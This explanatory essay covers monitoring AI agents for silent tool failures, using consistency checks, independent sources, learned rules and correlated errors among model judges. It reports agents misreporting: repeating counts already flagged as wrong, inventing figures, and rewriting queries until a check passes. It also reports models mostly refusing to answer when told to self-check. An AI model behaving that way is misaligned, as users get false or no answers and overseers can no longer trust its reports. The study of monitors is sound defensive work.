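Suppose warehouse B sells about 10 units a day and the agent orders 200 whenever the count falls below 100. Orders are then about 20 days apart. One day the service counts only part of the warehouse and returns 40 units when B holds 260, so the agent places an order four days after the last one. Nothing in the trace contradicts the 40. But if no two orders in the past two years were less than 15 days apart, a monitor can flag this one as unusual without knowing the true count, and a person can then check the warehouse before the goods arrive.

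The original failure is harder to detect this way because the agent did nothing, and most of its runs end without an order, so no single run looks odd. A monitor would have to track the time since the last order across many runs. By the time B is down to 30 units, an order is about a week overdue. An alarm set to go off after 25 days without an order would do so while B still has about 50 units, enough for five more days of sales.

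This works only if past orders were regular and mostly free of the same error. If demand varies so much that orders come 5 to 60 days apart, neither the early order nor the missing one is unusual. And if the filter has never worked, the history contains no normal pattern to compare with.

Some actions stand out even without such a detailed history. The command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform was one, because few routine operations remove a live database and its backups together. A monitor could have held it for review without knowing that the state file was the wrong one.

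In the warehouse example, count errors too small to cause an unusual order also do little damage. If the service returns 90 when B holds 110, the agent orders two days early. In other tasks, a harmful action can look normal. An agent that relies on an outdated customer record may send a $50 refund to the wrong person, and that refund looks the same as hundreds of others.

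## Can extra queries to the same source expose a false answer?

A monitor can send the source further questions and check whether the answers are consistent, even if no action has looked unusual. This works well for detecting an ignored filter, because a service that skips part of a request usually gives answers that contradict each other. It fails when every answer contains the same error, as with the deliveries missing from both ledgers.

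### Questions whose answers must agree

Software testers often work on programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running such a program again on a related input. Suppose a program looks for the shortest route on a map of two-way roads and reports 34 km from A to B. Proving that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem. But the shortest route from B to A must also be 34 km, and if the reported route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to 34 km. A mismatch reveals a bug, even though the tester still doesn't know the right distance.

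A rule that links the answers to several related questions is called a *metamorphic relation*. It is one kind of *invariant*, a property that every correct response must satisfy, so a violation proves that something is wrong. Satisfying the relation proves much less, because a buggy program may give 34 km in both directions when the true distance is 30 km.

Chen and colleagues intended the method for live systems as well as for testing, because nobody normally verifies a live system's output. They required that the extra queries not change the live database. A harness that checks an agent's tools needs the same rule, so it can safely request a second stock count but shouldn't place a second order as a check.

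### The count identity

Dip and colleagues built this idea into a harness they call SilentGuard. Its main check applies to counts. When the purchasing agent asks how many units warehouse B holds, the harness also asks how many units are outside B and how many there are in total. On a correct service,

units in B + units outside B = all units

| Service | In B | Outside B | Sum | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
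| Applies the filter | 30 | 370 | 400 | 400 |
| Ignores the filter | 400 | 400 | 800 | 400 |

The sum of 800 can't be right if there are only 400 units. The harness can now detect that the service didn't answer the question, but not that the correct count is 30.

Requests with several conditions need a check for each. Suppose the agent asks for undamaged units in warehouse B, and the service ignores the warehouse but applies the damage filter. Of the 400 units, 380 are undamaged, so the agent receives 380. If the harness only tests the damage condition, it gets 380 undamaged and 20 damaged units, which add up to the 400 that the service reports for "warehouse B". Only the test of the warehouse condition fails, because 380 + 380 isn't 380. In general, if *N* is the count for the full request, *M*ᵢ the count with condition *i* reversed and *T*ᵢ the count with condition *i* left out, then

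*N* + *M*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ for every condition *i*

This takes two extra queries per condition. In a test on 36 tasks, the full check flagged 97.2% of faulty results. Testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught as many, with an average of 2.3 extra queries per faulty result. Correct results still need the full number of queries, because every condition has to be tested.

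Rigger and Su (2020) had already used a similar identity to test databases in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*. They split a query into parts whose results must add up to the original result, and found 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite, including 77 that made the database return wrong results. They used three parts instead of two because a database condition can be true, false or unknown. For example, if 25 of the company's units are on a truck and have no warehouse recorded, a correct service may report 30 units in B, 345 outside B and 400 in total. A two-part check would wrongly flag these answers. Dip and colleagues use the two-part version and list this as a limitation.

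Counts can also change between queries, so a delivery that arrives between two of them would break the identity and cause a false alarm. SilentGuard repeats a failed check once, which should remove some of these false alarms. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

### Cheaper checks

The *value-swap check* repeats the request with a different filter value. If warehouse C also appears to hold 400 units, the service has probably ignored the filter. On real APIs, it caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. The check needs only one extra query per filter, but two warehouses can hold the same number by chance, so it suits large counts better than small ones.

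The *published-parameter check* needs no extra query to the data. Many services publish a machine-readable list of the parameters they accept. If the stock service lists only "warehouse_id", the harness can reject a request that uses "warehouse" before it runs and return the valid names to the agent. The agent can then correct its request and get the true count of 30, which the count identity can't provide. But the check doesn't help if the name is valid and the value isn't, or if the service takes all its filters as one line of text.

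The natural check for a database change is *read-after-write*, where the harness reads an order back after it is placed. Agents often skip this step. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash that completed a task in two calls, one to fetch results and one to write them to a file. It didn't look at the folder first or read the file afterwards. Across 43 tasks, unchecked writes like this were the agent's most common rule violation.

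A good read-after-write check compares the record's details. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that exists in the database but lacks some required fields. A check that only tests whether the invoice exists would pass it. The paper's checks return true, false or unknown, because many systems show the old data for a short time after a change. If the harness treated "not visible yet" as "failed", the agent might send the same order twice.

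Reading back mainly prevents false successes. In an experiment with three model families, described in *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) found that it lowered the rate of incorrect final reports by 27.8 percentage points on average, though the benefit varied a lot between models. It would not help the purchasing agent, which had not written anything to read back. If the agent had placed an order based on a false count, reading the order back would only confirm that the order exists.

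### Why services ignore part of a request

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, lets a server ignore a search filter it doesn't support and return more records than the client asked for. In FHIR Chat's *Unsupported search parameters* (2016), the developer Grahame Grieve explains that the server can attach a link to the results showing what it did, but the client has to read that link to notice that a filter was ignored. A client can also ask the server to reject unknown filters, but according to FHIR Chat's *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), not every server supports that request. One participant in that discussion called silently ignoring filters dangerous in healthcare.

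Dip and colleagues surveyed 15 public research APIs and found silent failures in 11. Ten ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count. In the worst case, ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225. Three APIs dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. When a request exceeded the page limit, six of the 14 APIs that could be tested returned fewer records than requested, with no error.

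Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, looked at commercial services and asked what predicts a silent failure. They sent four requests to a service that searches for people by seniority and company size:

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (none) | 160,884 |

All four queries returned a success status. The service requires "vp", so "vice_president" matched nobody. It also requires a comma in the size range, so it discarded the hyphenated range and returned the same count as with no range. The discarded range is more dangerous because its count looks less suspicious than an empty result.

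Li and colleagues detected such failures by comparing three requests: one with a valid value, one with a slightly wrong value and one without the filter. They scored 219 wrong values and names sent to services from 27 vendors. When a parameter's rules were in a form that a program can check, the agent got an error in all 111 cases. When the rules appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. (These figures leave out wrong values that the service interpreted correctly.)

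The contrast is weaker evidence about the vendors than it seems, because all requests went through Monid, an intermediary that checks them against the published rules. Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The experiment does show that a harness can catch these mistakes if somebody writes the rules in a checkable form. Such rules are often missing, and only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API documents had any. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, and they tested only cheap, read-only services available through it, so the 44 of 61 isn't an estimate for APIs in general.

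They also tested 12 models on these services. One description gave only "executive" as an example, though the service accepted at least 18 department names. In all 88 attempts, the models used a name that the service didn't recognise. When the researchers put the accepted names into the machine-readable rules, none of 89 attempts failed this way. Anyone who controls the tool's description can therefore easily fix this part of the problem.

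Without the fix, agents rarely recovered. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, 11 agents tried another value and none found the data. In 41% of the runs the agent told the user, sometimes with a caveat, that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 results. Repeating a request without its filter is a useful check, but the agent mustn't report the unfiltered result as the answer.

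### Evidence, permission and enforcement

A failed check is useful only if it changes what the agent reports. Dip and colleagues tested this with 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 records, such as how many samples came from a tumour and had passed quality control. The catalogue returned only counts. Its records were invented, so models couldn't know the answers from training. In each faulty run, one of six faults affected every request. For example, the catalogue might ignore the last filter or report a total one too high.

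The study separated the effects of three things: evidence that the count was wrong, permission to *abstain* (answer that the count can't be determined), and enforcement by the harness. The table shows averages over seven open models.

| What the harness did | Wrong with a fault | Correct with a fault | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Passed on a judge's opinion, no extra queries | 71.7% | 16.3% | 80.7% |
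| Blocked what that judge flagged | 70.8% | 16.7% | 83.7% |
| Passed on a judge's opinion, with extra queries | 71.2% | 17.4% | 86.5% |
| Blocked what that judge flagged | 6.1% | 3.5% | 81.7% |
| Warned the agent after a failed count check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and permitted it to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

Blocking and the extra queries achieved equally little on their own. When the judge that saw the extra queries could only advise, the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs. Agents did notice the warnings, as their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They seem to have preferred giving a doubtful number to giving none.

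Permission to abstain changed that for only some models. With both a warning and permission to abstain, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. Permission without evidence barely helped. When a prompt told agents to distrust tools and allowed them to abstain, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

SilentGuard has the harness, rather than the model, decide which counts the agent can report. If a count fails an exact check twice, the harness removes it from the response. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After two rejections, it answers on the agent's behalf that the count can't be determined. Under this rule, no model gave wrong answers more than 4% of the time.

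Wrong answers rose to 8.8% in a version that also accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible instead of removing it. Some agents kept changing the query until a count passed the check, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

Asking the same question twice doesn't help against faults like these. When the harness resent every request and kept the second response, 74.4% of answers were still wrong, because the catalogue returned the same false information each time. In another benchmark, repeating requests did work for faults that cleared after one or two calls, but it also duplicated bookings and payments.

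Dip and colleagues later ran the main comparison on three versions of GPT-5.6. The table shows the share of wrong answers under a fault, and the last row gives the average share of correct answers without one.

| Model | No guard | Told to run the check itself | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 3.9% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
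| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 6.9% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |
| Correct without a fault | 92.1% | 20.4% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 98.1% |

Sol was the most likely to repeat a wrong count and the most responsive to a warning. So a stronger model may need less enforcement, but it still needs the extra queries. Telling the models to run the check themselves stopped most wrong answers, but they then answered only a fifth of the questions correctly when nothing was wrong. Dip and colleagues suspect that the models mostly refused to answer. The runs took place on the internal platform of Genentech, where some of the researchers work, and the company doesn't release the logs, so outsiders can't examine why.

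### What abstaining costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers but rarely gives correct ones. On the seven open models, 95.8% of its answers under a fault were "unknown", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one fault, in which the catalogue ignored the word "not". The original count was often right in those runs, but the check failed because one of its queries contains "not".

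A fair comparison therefore has to count both wrong answers and unanswered questions. *Coverage* is the share of runs that get an answer, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A monitor that blocks everything has no wrong answers but also no coverage, so neither number alone is enough to judge a monitor.

Dip and colleagues calculated both for a mixture in which a quarter of runs have a fault. Without a guard, agents answer 90% of questions and 24.6% of their answers are wrong. With SilentGuard they answer 67%, and 3.3% are wrong. For 1,000 questions, that means:

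- No guard gives about 680 right answers and 220 wrong ones.
- SilentGuard gives about 645 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

The company gives up about 35 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. SilentGuard is the better choice on these faults if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. A purchasing agent easily meets that condition, since an unknown count only means that somebody has to check.

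Abstaining is worthwhile only if the monitor can distinguish bad answers from good ones. Gurram tested a monitor that made no extra queries and abstained after repeated tool errors or when an answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The tool-error check stopped 3.2% of runs in which Gurram had altered a tool call and 3.5% of unaltered runs on the same tasks. Once the agents had clear tool descriptions and made fewer malformed calls, the monitor did worse than abstaining at random.

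SilentGuard's advantage also shrinks on faults that its designers didn't have in mind. After fixing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model:

| Harness | Wrong | Correct | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 (61.1%) | 84 (38.9%) | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 (24.5%) | 41 (19.0%) | 122 (56.5%) |
| Automatic repair | 102 (47.2%) | 79 (36.6%) | 35 (16.2%) |

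SilentGuard withheld 79 wrong counts but also 43 correct ones. On the tested faults, withholding is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. SilentGuard also let through 53 wrong counts, all from two fault types that the check missed entirely or in part.

The last row shows why the harness shouldn't try to repair a count. The repair version recalculated failed counts by another route. On the original faults, it recovered the correct answer in 57.3% of runs and gave a wrong one in only 3.0%, which looks much better than abstaining. But on the new faults, it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified, and a user couldn't have told them from the correct ones.

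### The simplest check on real APIs

The count identity looks less useful in the experiments on real services. Dip and colleagues asked the seven open models to answer questions using nine public APIs, after changing one filter name in the documentation. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs. With SilentGuard, the share fell to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. But the published-parameter check alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong and 70.8% correct. Agents recovered so often because the harness told them which filter names the API accepts.

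No wrong answers remained on ChEMBL's API, but 57% of answers were still wrong on the API of a gene database run by NCBI, an American research centre. The gene database's API takes its filters as one line of text, so the agent can't learn how to write the correct filter from having the wrong parameter rejected.

The parameter check doesn't help when the documentation gives the right parameter name but the wrong format. When the documentation specified dates in day-month-year order, the wildlife database iNaturalist silently ignored the dates, and every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. Adding SilentGuard's value-swap check lowered the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but almost all the rest were "unknown" and only 2.9% were correct. Some wrong counts passed because the live total changed slightly between the two queries, so the filter appeared to work.

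A company would probably do best to start with the parameter check, because it adds almost no overhead and lets the agent recover. Extra queries are worth adding for the faults that the parameter check misses. Of 84 operations in the documentation of 13 public APIs, 61 allowed at least one exact check of the results, but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single record did. In the catalogue experiment, SilentGuard increased the time of a faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and nearly tripled token use.

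### Rules learned from earlier runs

Many tools don't allow an exact check. A harness can instead learn patterns in their correct results and flag any result that breaks them. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, learned such patterns from runs where the tools had worked. If a price was a number in at least three examples and always above zero, their program recorded a rule that prices are positive. Other rules required a returned flight number to match the requested one, or a currency to be one that had appeared before. The program extracted 15,041 such rules from 400 workflows in under two seconds.

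When a result breaks a rule, the harness adds a note describing the problem and listing other tools that could do the same step. The agent can ignore the note. In ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, these notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

The improvement came from the list of tools. In a separate test, warnings without the list did no better than no warning, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Dip and colleagues' finding that warnings barely help. But a warning is more useful when the agent has another source to check, and their catalogue gave the agent no better source for the count.

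Learned rules also raise false alarms, since a new currency may be valid. On the harder ToolMaze tasks, they flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of correct ones. If 1% of results were faulty, about 37% of the flags would be correct. In tasks without faults, the notes helped five runs succeed and caused five others to fail. When a result breaks a learned rule, SilentGuard therefore only warns. It withholds a value only when an exact check fails.

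The bigger problem is that the rules cover only the kinds of error their designers anticipated. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested them on faults modelled on Wu's incidents, written by someone who didn't know the rules, detection fell to about 46%. With one of the two models, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as a number in the wrong field, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. Among the unguarded runs where the researchers could trace false values, about a fifth carried one into a later tool call or the final answer. The benchmark still counted about two thirds of that fifth as successes.

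The rules don't catch the purchasing agent's failure, because a count of 400 is a positive whole number in the usual field and breaks none of the rules. When Dip and colleagues applied learned rules to their catalogue, the rules fired on 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

### Errors that fit together

Exact checks miss fewer kinds of fault, but some of the ones they miss are ordinary. Suppose the stock service matches warehouse names by their first letter, and the company has an annex called B2. A query for B then includes the annex, while a query for everything outside B leaves it out. The two counts still add up to the total, and swapping B for C still changes the result. Dip and colleagues tested a similar new fault, in which the catalogue matched words by their stem. It produced 32 wrong counts in 36 tasks, and the count check never fired.

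The agent's query can also mean something different from the user's question. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from APIs that take filters as text and found that the count identity would have caught 8. In another 14, the agent had dropped one of the user's conditions. In the other 38, it had written a query that was consistent but meant something else, for example by searching for a plain word instead of filtering by a field.

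Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked agents for certified pre-owned cars. The documentation listed only "used" and "new", although the service also accepted a code for certified cars. In all 23 attempts, the agent searched for "used" and got a list of 21 plausible cars. The filter had worked, so no comparison of the service's answers could show the mistake. A monitor would have to compare the query with what the user wanted.

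When the source's own records are wrong, its answers to extra queries will agree with the error. After the barcode scanner missed the deliveries from warehouse B, the stock service would report 400 units in B, 370 elsewhere and 770 in total, which add up correctly. Dip and colleagues built an extreme version, a catalogue that inflated its counts and adjusted its other answers to match. The full check caught 2.8% of its false counts, and checking the conditions in random order did no better. The company needs information that doesn't come from the scanner to find out that warehouse B holds 30 units.

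## When does a second source give an independent check?

If the stock service's records are wrong, querying the service again won't reveal the error, but comparing the records with another source might. An *independent source* is a second source of the same fact that does not share the first one's causes of error. Two sources can be independent for some faults but not for others.

### Comparing two sources

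A comparison has four steps:

1. Name the premise that the action depends on. The purchasing agent places no order because it takes warehouse B to hold at least 100 units.
2. Find a source whose information about that premise arrives by another route.
3. Compare the two values, with a tolerance for harmless differences.
4. Decide what a disagreement means and what happens next.

The company has two candidates for the second source. One is the scanner log, which lists every unit the barcode scanner recorded entering or leaving warehouse B. The other is a stock figure worked out without the scanner, from the last hand count, suppliers' delivery notes and the shop's sales. If the last hand count was 250 units, and since then suppliers have delivered 600 and the shop has sold 820, B should hold 250 + 600 − 820 = 30 units.

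The table shows what each source would report under three faults. B really holds 30 units in every case.

| Fault | Stock service | Scanner log | Deliveries minus sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service ignores the filter | 400 | 30 | 30 |
| The scanner missed 370 outgoing units | 400 | 400 | 30 |
| A thief took 370 units | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The scanner log reveals the ignored filter but not the scanner's own omission. Subtracting sales from deliveries reveals both, so it is the better choice here. Neither check reveals the theft, because theft creates no scan or sale record. Invoice matching, an old control against fraud, also compares separate records.

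Two correct sources rarely match exactly. The shop records a sale when the customer pays, but the unit may leave the shelf a day later. At 10 sales a day, the calculated stock is then about 10 units below the actual stock, and a tolerance of 20 units would allow for this difference.

A wider tolerance is the wrong remedy for some other differences. If a delivery note lists 20 cartons of ten and a program reads it as 20 units, the result is 180 too low, and the program should convert cartons to units. Similarly, if the company compares the live stock count with last night's copy of the delivery records, this morning's delivery of 200 units looks like an error of 200. The company should compare both values as of the same moment, such as midnight.

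Engineers faced these problems long before agents existed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs controlled movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay. The two processors did not run in step, so the delay presumably kept brief timing differences from triggering a false alarm.

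A disagreement shows that at least one value is wrong, but not which one. On the A310, detecting the disagreement was enough, because backup procedures let the crew fly on and land safely. Swedish State Railways likewise turned signals red around Gothenburg when two programs gave different results. The purchasing agent has no equally safe default. An unnecessary order ties up money, and a missing one may leave the shelf empty, so somebody has to count the stock.

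### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too high. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that MCAS got its data from only one angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. The software responded to the false reading as its designers intended.

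The aircraft had another angle-of-attack sensor. Comparing the two readings would have shown that at least one was wrong, and MCAS could then have stayed inactive. Identifying the faulty sensor would have required further evidence, such as a reading from a third sensor. Keeping MCAS inactive would also leave the crew without its help on a flight where the nose really is too high, so the designers would have had to decide whether that was worse than letting MCAS act on a false reading.

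Boeing had planned an alert for when the sensors disagreed, but a US congressional committee found that it did not work on about 80% of the 737 MAX fleet, Business Jet Traveler reports. Even a working alert would have left the response to the pilots. Boeing had assumed that crews would respond within three seconds, but according to AirlineRatings the Lion Air crew took longer. If MCAS had compared the sensors itself, that check would not have depended on the crew's speed, just as SilentGuard's blocking does not depend on the agent acting on a warning.

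The single sensor was only part of the cause. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that KNKT listed nine contributing factors. Similar problems had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but the crew's defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) adds that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction.

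In March 2019, false sensor values led MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to push down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX until it hit the ground. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. A bird that hits one sensor will usually miss the other, so comparing the two is a good way to catch this kind of fault. But if mechanics set both sensors with the same faulty tool, the readings could agree and both be wrong.

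### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose the stock service and the calculation from deliveries and sales are each wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2% × 2% = 0.04% of cases, or 4 out of 10,000.

Now suppose that a shared cause makes both wrong in 1% of cases, while each is still wrong 2% of the time overall. With *p* for each source's error rate and *c* for the share of cases with the common cause,

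both wrong = *c* + (*p* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*)

The second term covers the cases without the common cause. In those cases, each source is wrong with probability (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), independently of the other. With *p* = 2% and *c* = 1%, both sources are wrong in 1.01% of all cases, about 25 times as often as if their errors were fully independent.

The effect on detection is even greater, because a comparison misses a pair of errors only if they also match. Independent errors usually produce different wrong numbers. If one pair in 20 agrees within the tolerance, the comparison misses 0.2 errors in 10,000 cases. A shared cause tends to put the same wrong number in both sources, as the missed scans did in the two ledgers.

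| In 10,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared cause in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stock service wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Both sources wrong | 4 | 101 |
| Both wrong and matching | 0.2 | 100 |

The comparison therefore exposes almost all of the service's errors in one column and only half in the other. Improving each source separately does not help with the errors the comparison misses. If the company removed every error except those with the shared cause, both sources would still be wrong together 1% of the time. A third source would not help either if the same cause affected it.

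Errors in the other source, deliveries minus sales, cause false alarms. If the two sources' errors are independent, deliveries minus sales is wrong while the stock service is right in 196 of the 10,000 cases. The stock count would then be correct in about half of all disagreements, even before counting false alarms caused by timing differences. This is another reason not to let the harness replace the stock count automatically.

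A second count also catches more errors if the company compares the counts themselves, not just the resulting decisions. Two wrong counts, such as 400 and 150, differ widely but lead to the same decision not to order, so a monitor that compares only decisions would miss the error. When there are only two possible decisions, two wrong ones always match.

To measure how often both sources are wrong together, the company needs to know the true value in a sample of cases, for example from shelf counts. If it checks 300 random cases and never finds both sources wrong, it can be about 95% confident that this happens in less than 1% of cases. Showing that the rate is much lower takes far more checks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that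 life-critical software requires.

### Programs that failed together

Sources may not be independent even if different people built them separately. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system takes the majority result. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

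Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such inputs, given their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

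About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line from the angle between them. More than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Common failures involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

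Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of the method and co-author of the failure taxonomy in the first section, disputed the result. He and former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted faults in the critics' own programs without testing whether failures coincided. Counting identical faults can't show whether failures are independent, because different faults may cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, studied 20 programs from four universities in Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that study also found that failures were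 not independent.

Redundancy still helps, but much less than it would if programs failed independently. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 in a million for single programs and 40 in a million for groups of three. With independent failures, the individual rates would imply about one in a million for such groups. Both experiments used fairly small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the numbers would hold elsewhere.

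One of Knight and Leveson's critics argued that a group of programs gives a wrong result only if the programs fail in similar ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable result has also failed. That is true for an aircraft that needs an answer immediately, but a monitor does its job when it reports that the programs' answers differ.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

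*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in building several versions of a program. Companies also ask several language models the same question and trust the answer if the models agree. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two large collections. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the overlap was larger between models from the same company and between accurate models, even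 from different companies.

Shared mistakes can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Open-ended questions allow more varied errors than multiple choice, and in the test described earlier a Llama model seldom repeated a Qwen model's consistent mistakes. But models can share errors on open-ended questions too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models gave numerical estimates, their errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65, so their estimates tended to be too high or too low together.

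Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Five small open models, each run with two different prompts, served as ten judges of pairs of answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

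Combining six strong models with five weak ones raised the effective number to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority answer was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Adding models whose errors are more independent doesn't improve the majority answer if those models make too many more errors.

The formula also understates the danger of a cause of failure that affects every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups of models with the same pairwise correlations can all fail together at different rates. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. The exact gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number and errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern.

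### Several readers of one document

If the models all read the same false document, that document is a shared cause of error. In the Laika example from Yang and colleagues, another misled model asked for a second opinion would only have repeated "Albert II".

A different model can still catch a reading mistake, though even here the benefit may be small. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*) gave several fact-checking systems the same sound evidence for 300 claims, so the errors were mistakes in reading it. A single small model judged 186 claims correctly, and a vote over five readings by that model raised the number to 196. In another design, two models proposed findings and an auditor model checked them. Using a larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the approved verdicts more accurate or more independent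 of the single model's verdicts.

Agreement between models is harder to rely on when their shared evidence is false. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that three companies' models could agree almost perfectly while nearly all their answers repeated false statements from a shared set of documents. Agreement was highest when the evidence was most uniformly wrong, so it would mislead a monitor that treated agreement as a sign of correct answers.

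A better procedure is to have a model answer from each document separately and then compare the answers, so that one false document can't affect them all. The models can be copies of each other, provided that the documents have separate origins. For the purchasing agent, this means one model call for the stock service's figure of 400 and another for the delivery and sales records, although ordinary code is cheaper and more reliable for two numbers.

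### Tracing where a value came from

A *provenance record* lists the original observation behind a value, each system that copied or changed it, and the time of each step. It can show whether two sources are really copies of a third:

| Source | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|
| Warehouse ledger | Last hand count, then scanner feed |
| Accountants' ledger | Last hand count, then scanner feed |
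| Deliveries minus sales | Last hand count, then delivery notes and payments |

The harness can check where the values came from before it compares them. The two ledgers have the same origins, so their agreement adds almost no evidence that they are correct. Deliveries minus sales does not depend on the scanner, but it starts from the same hand count. If the person who counted wrote 620 instead of 250, all three values are 370 too high. A fresh count would expose the error, so the company needs one from time to time.

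The times also let the harness distinguish a stale copy from a real disagreement and reject a source older than the premise it is supposed to check.

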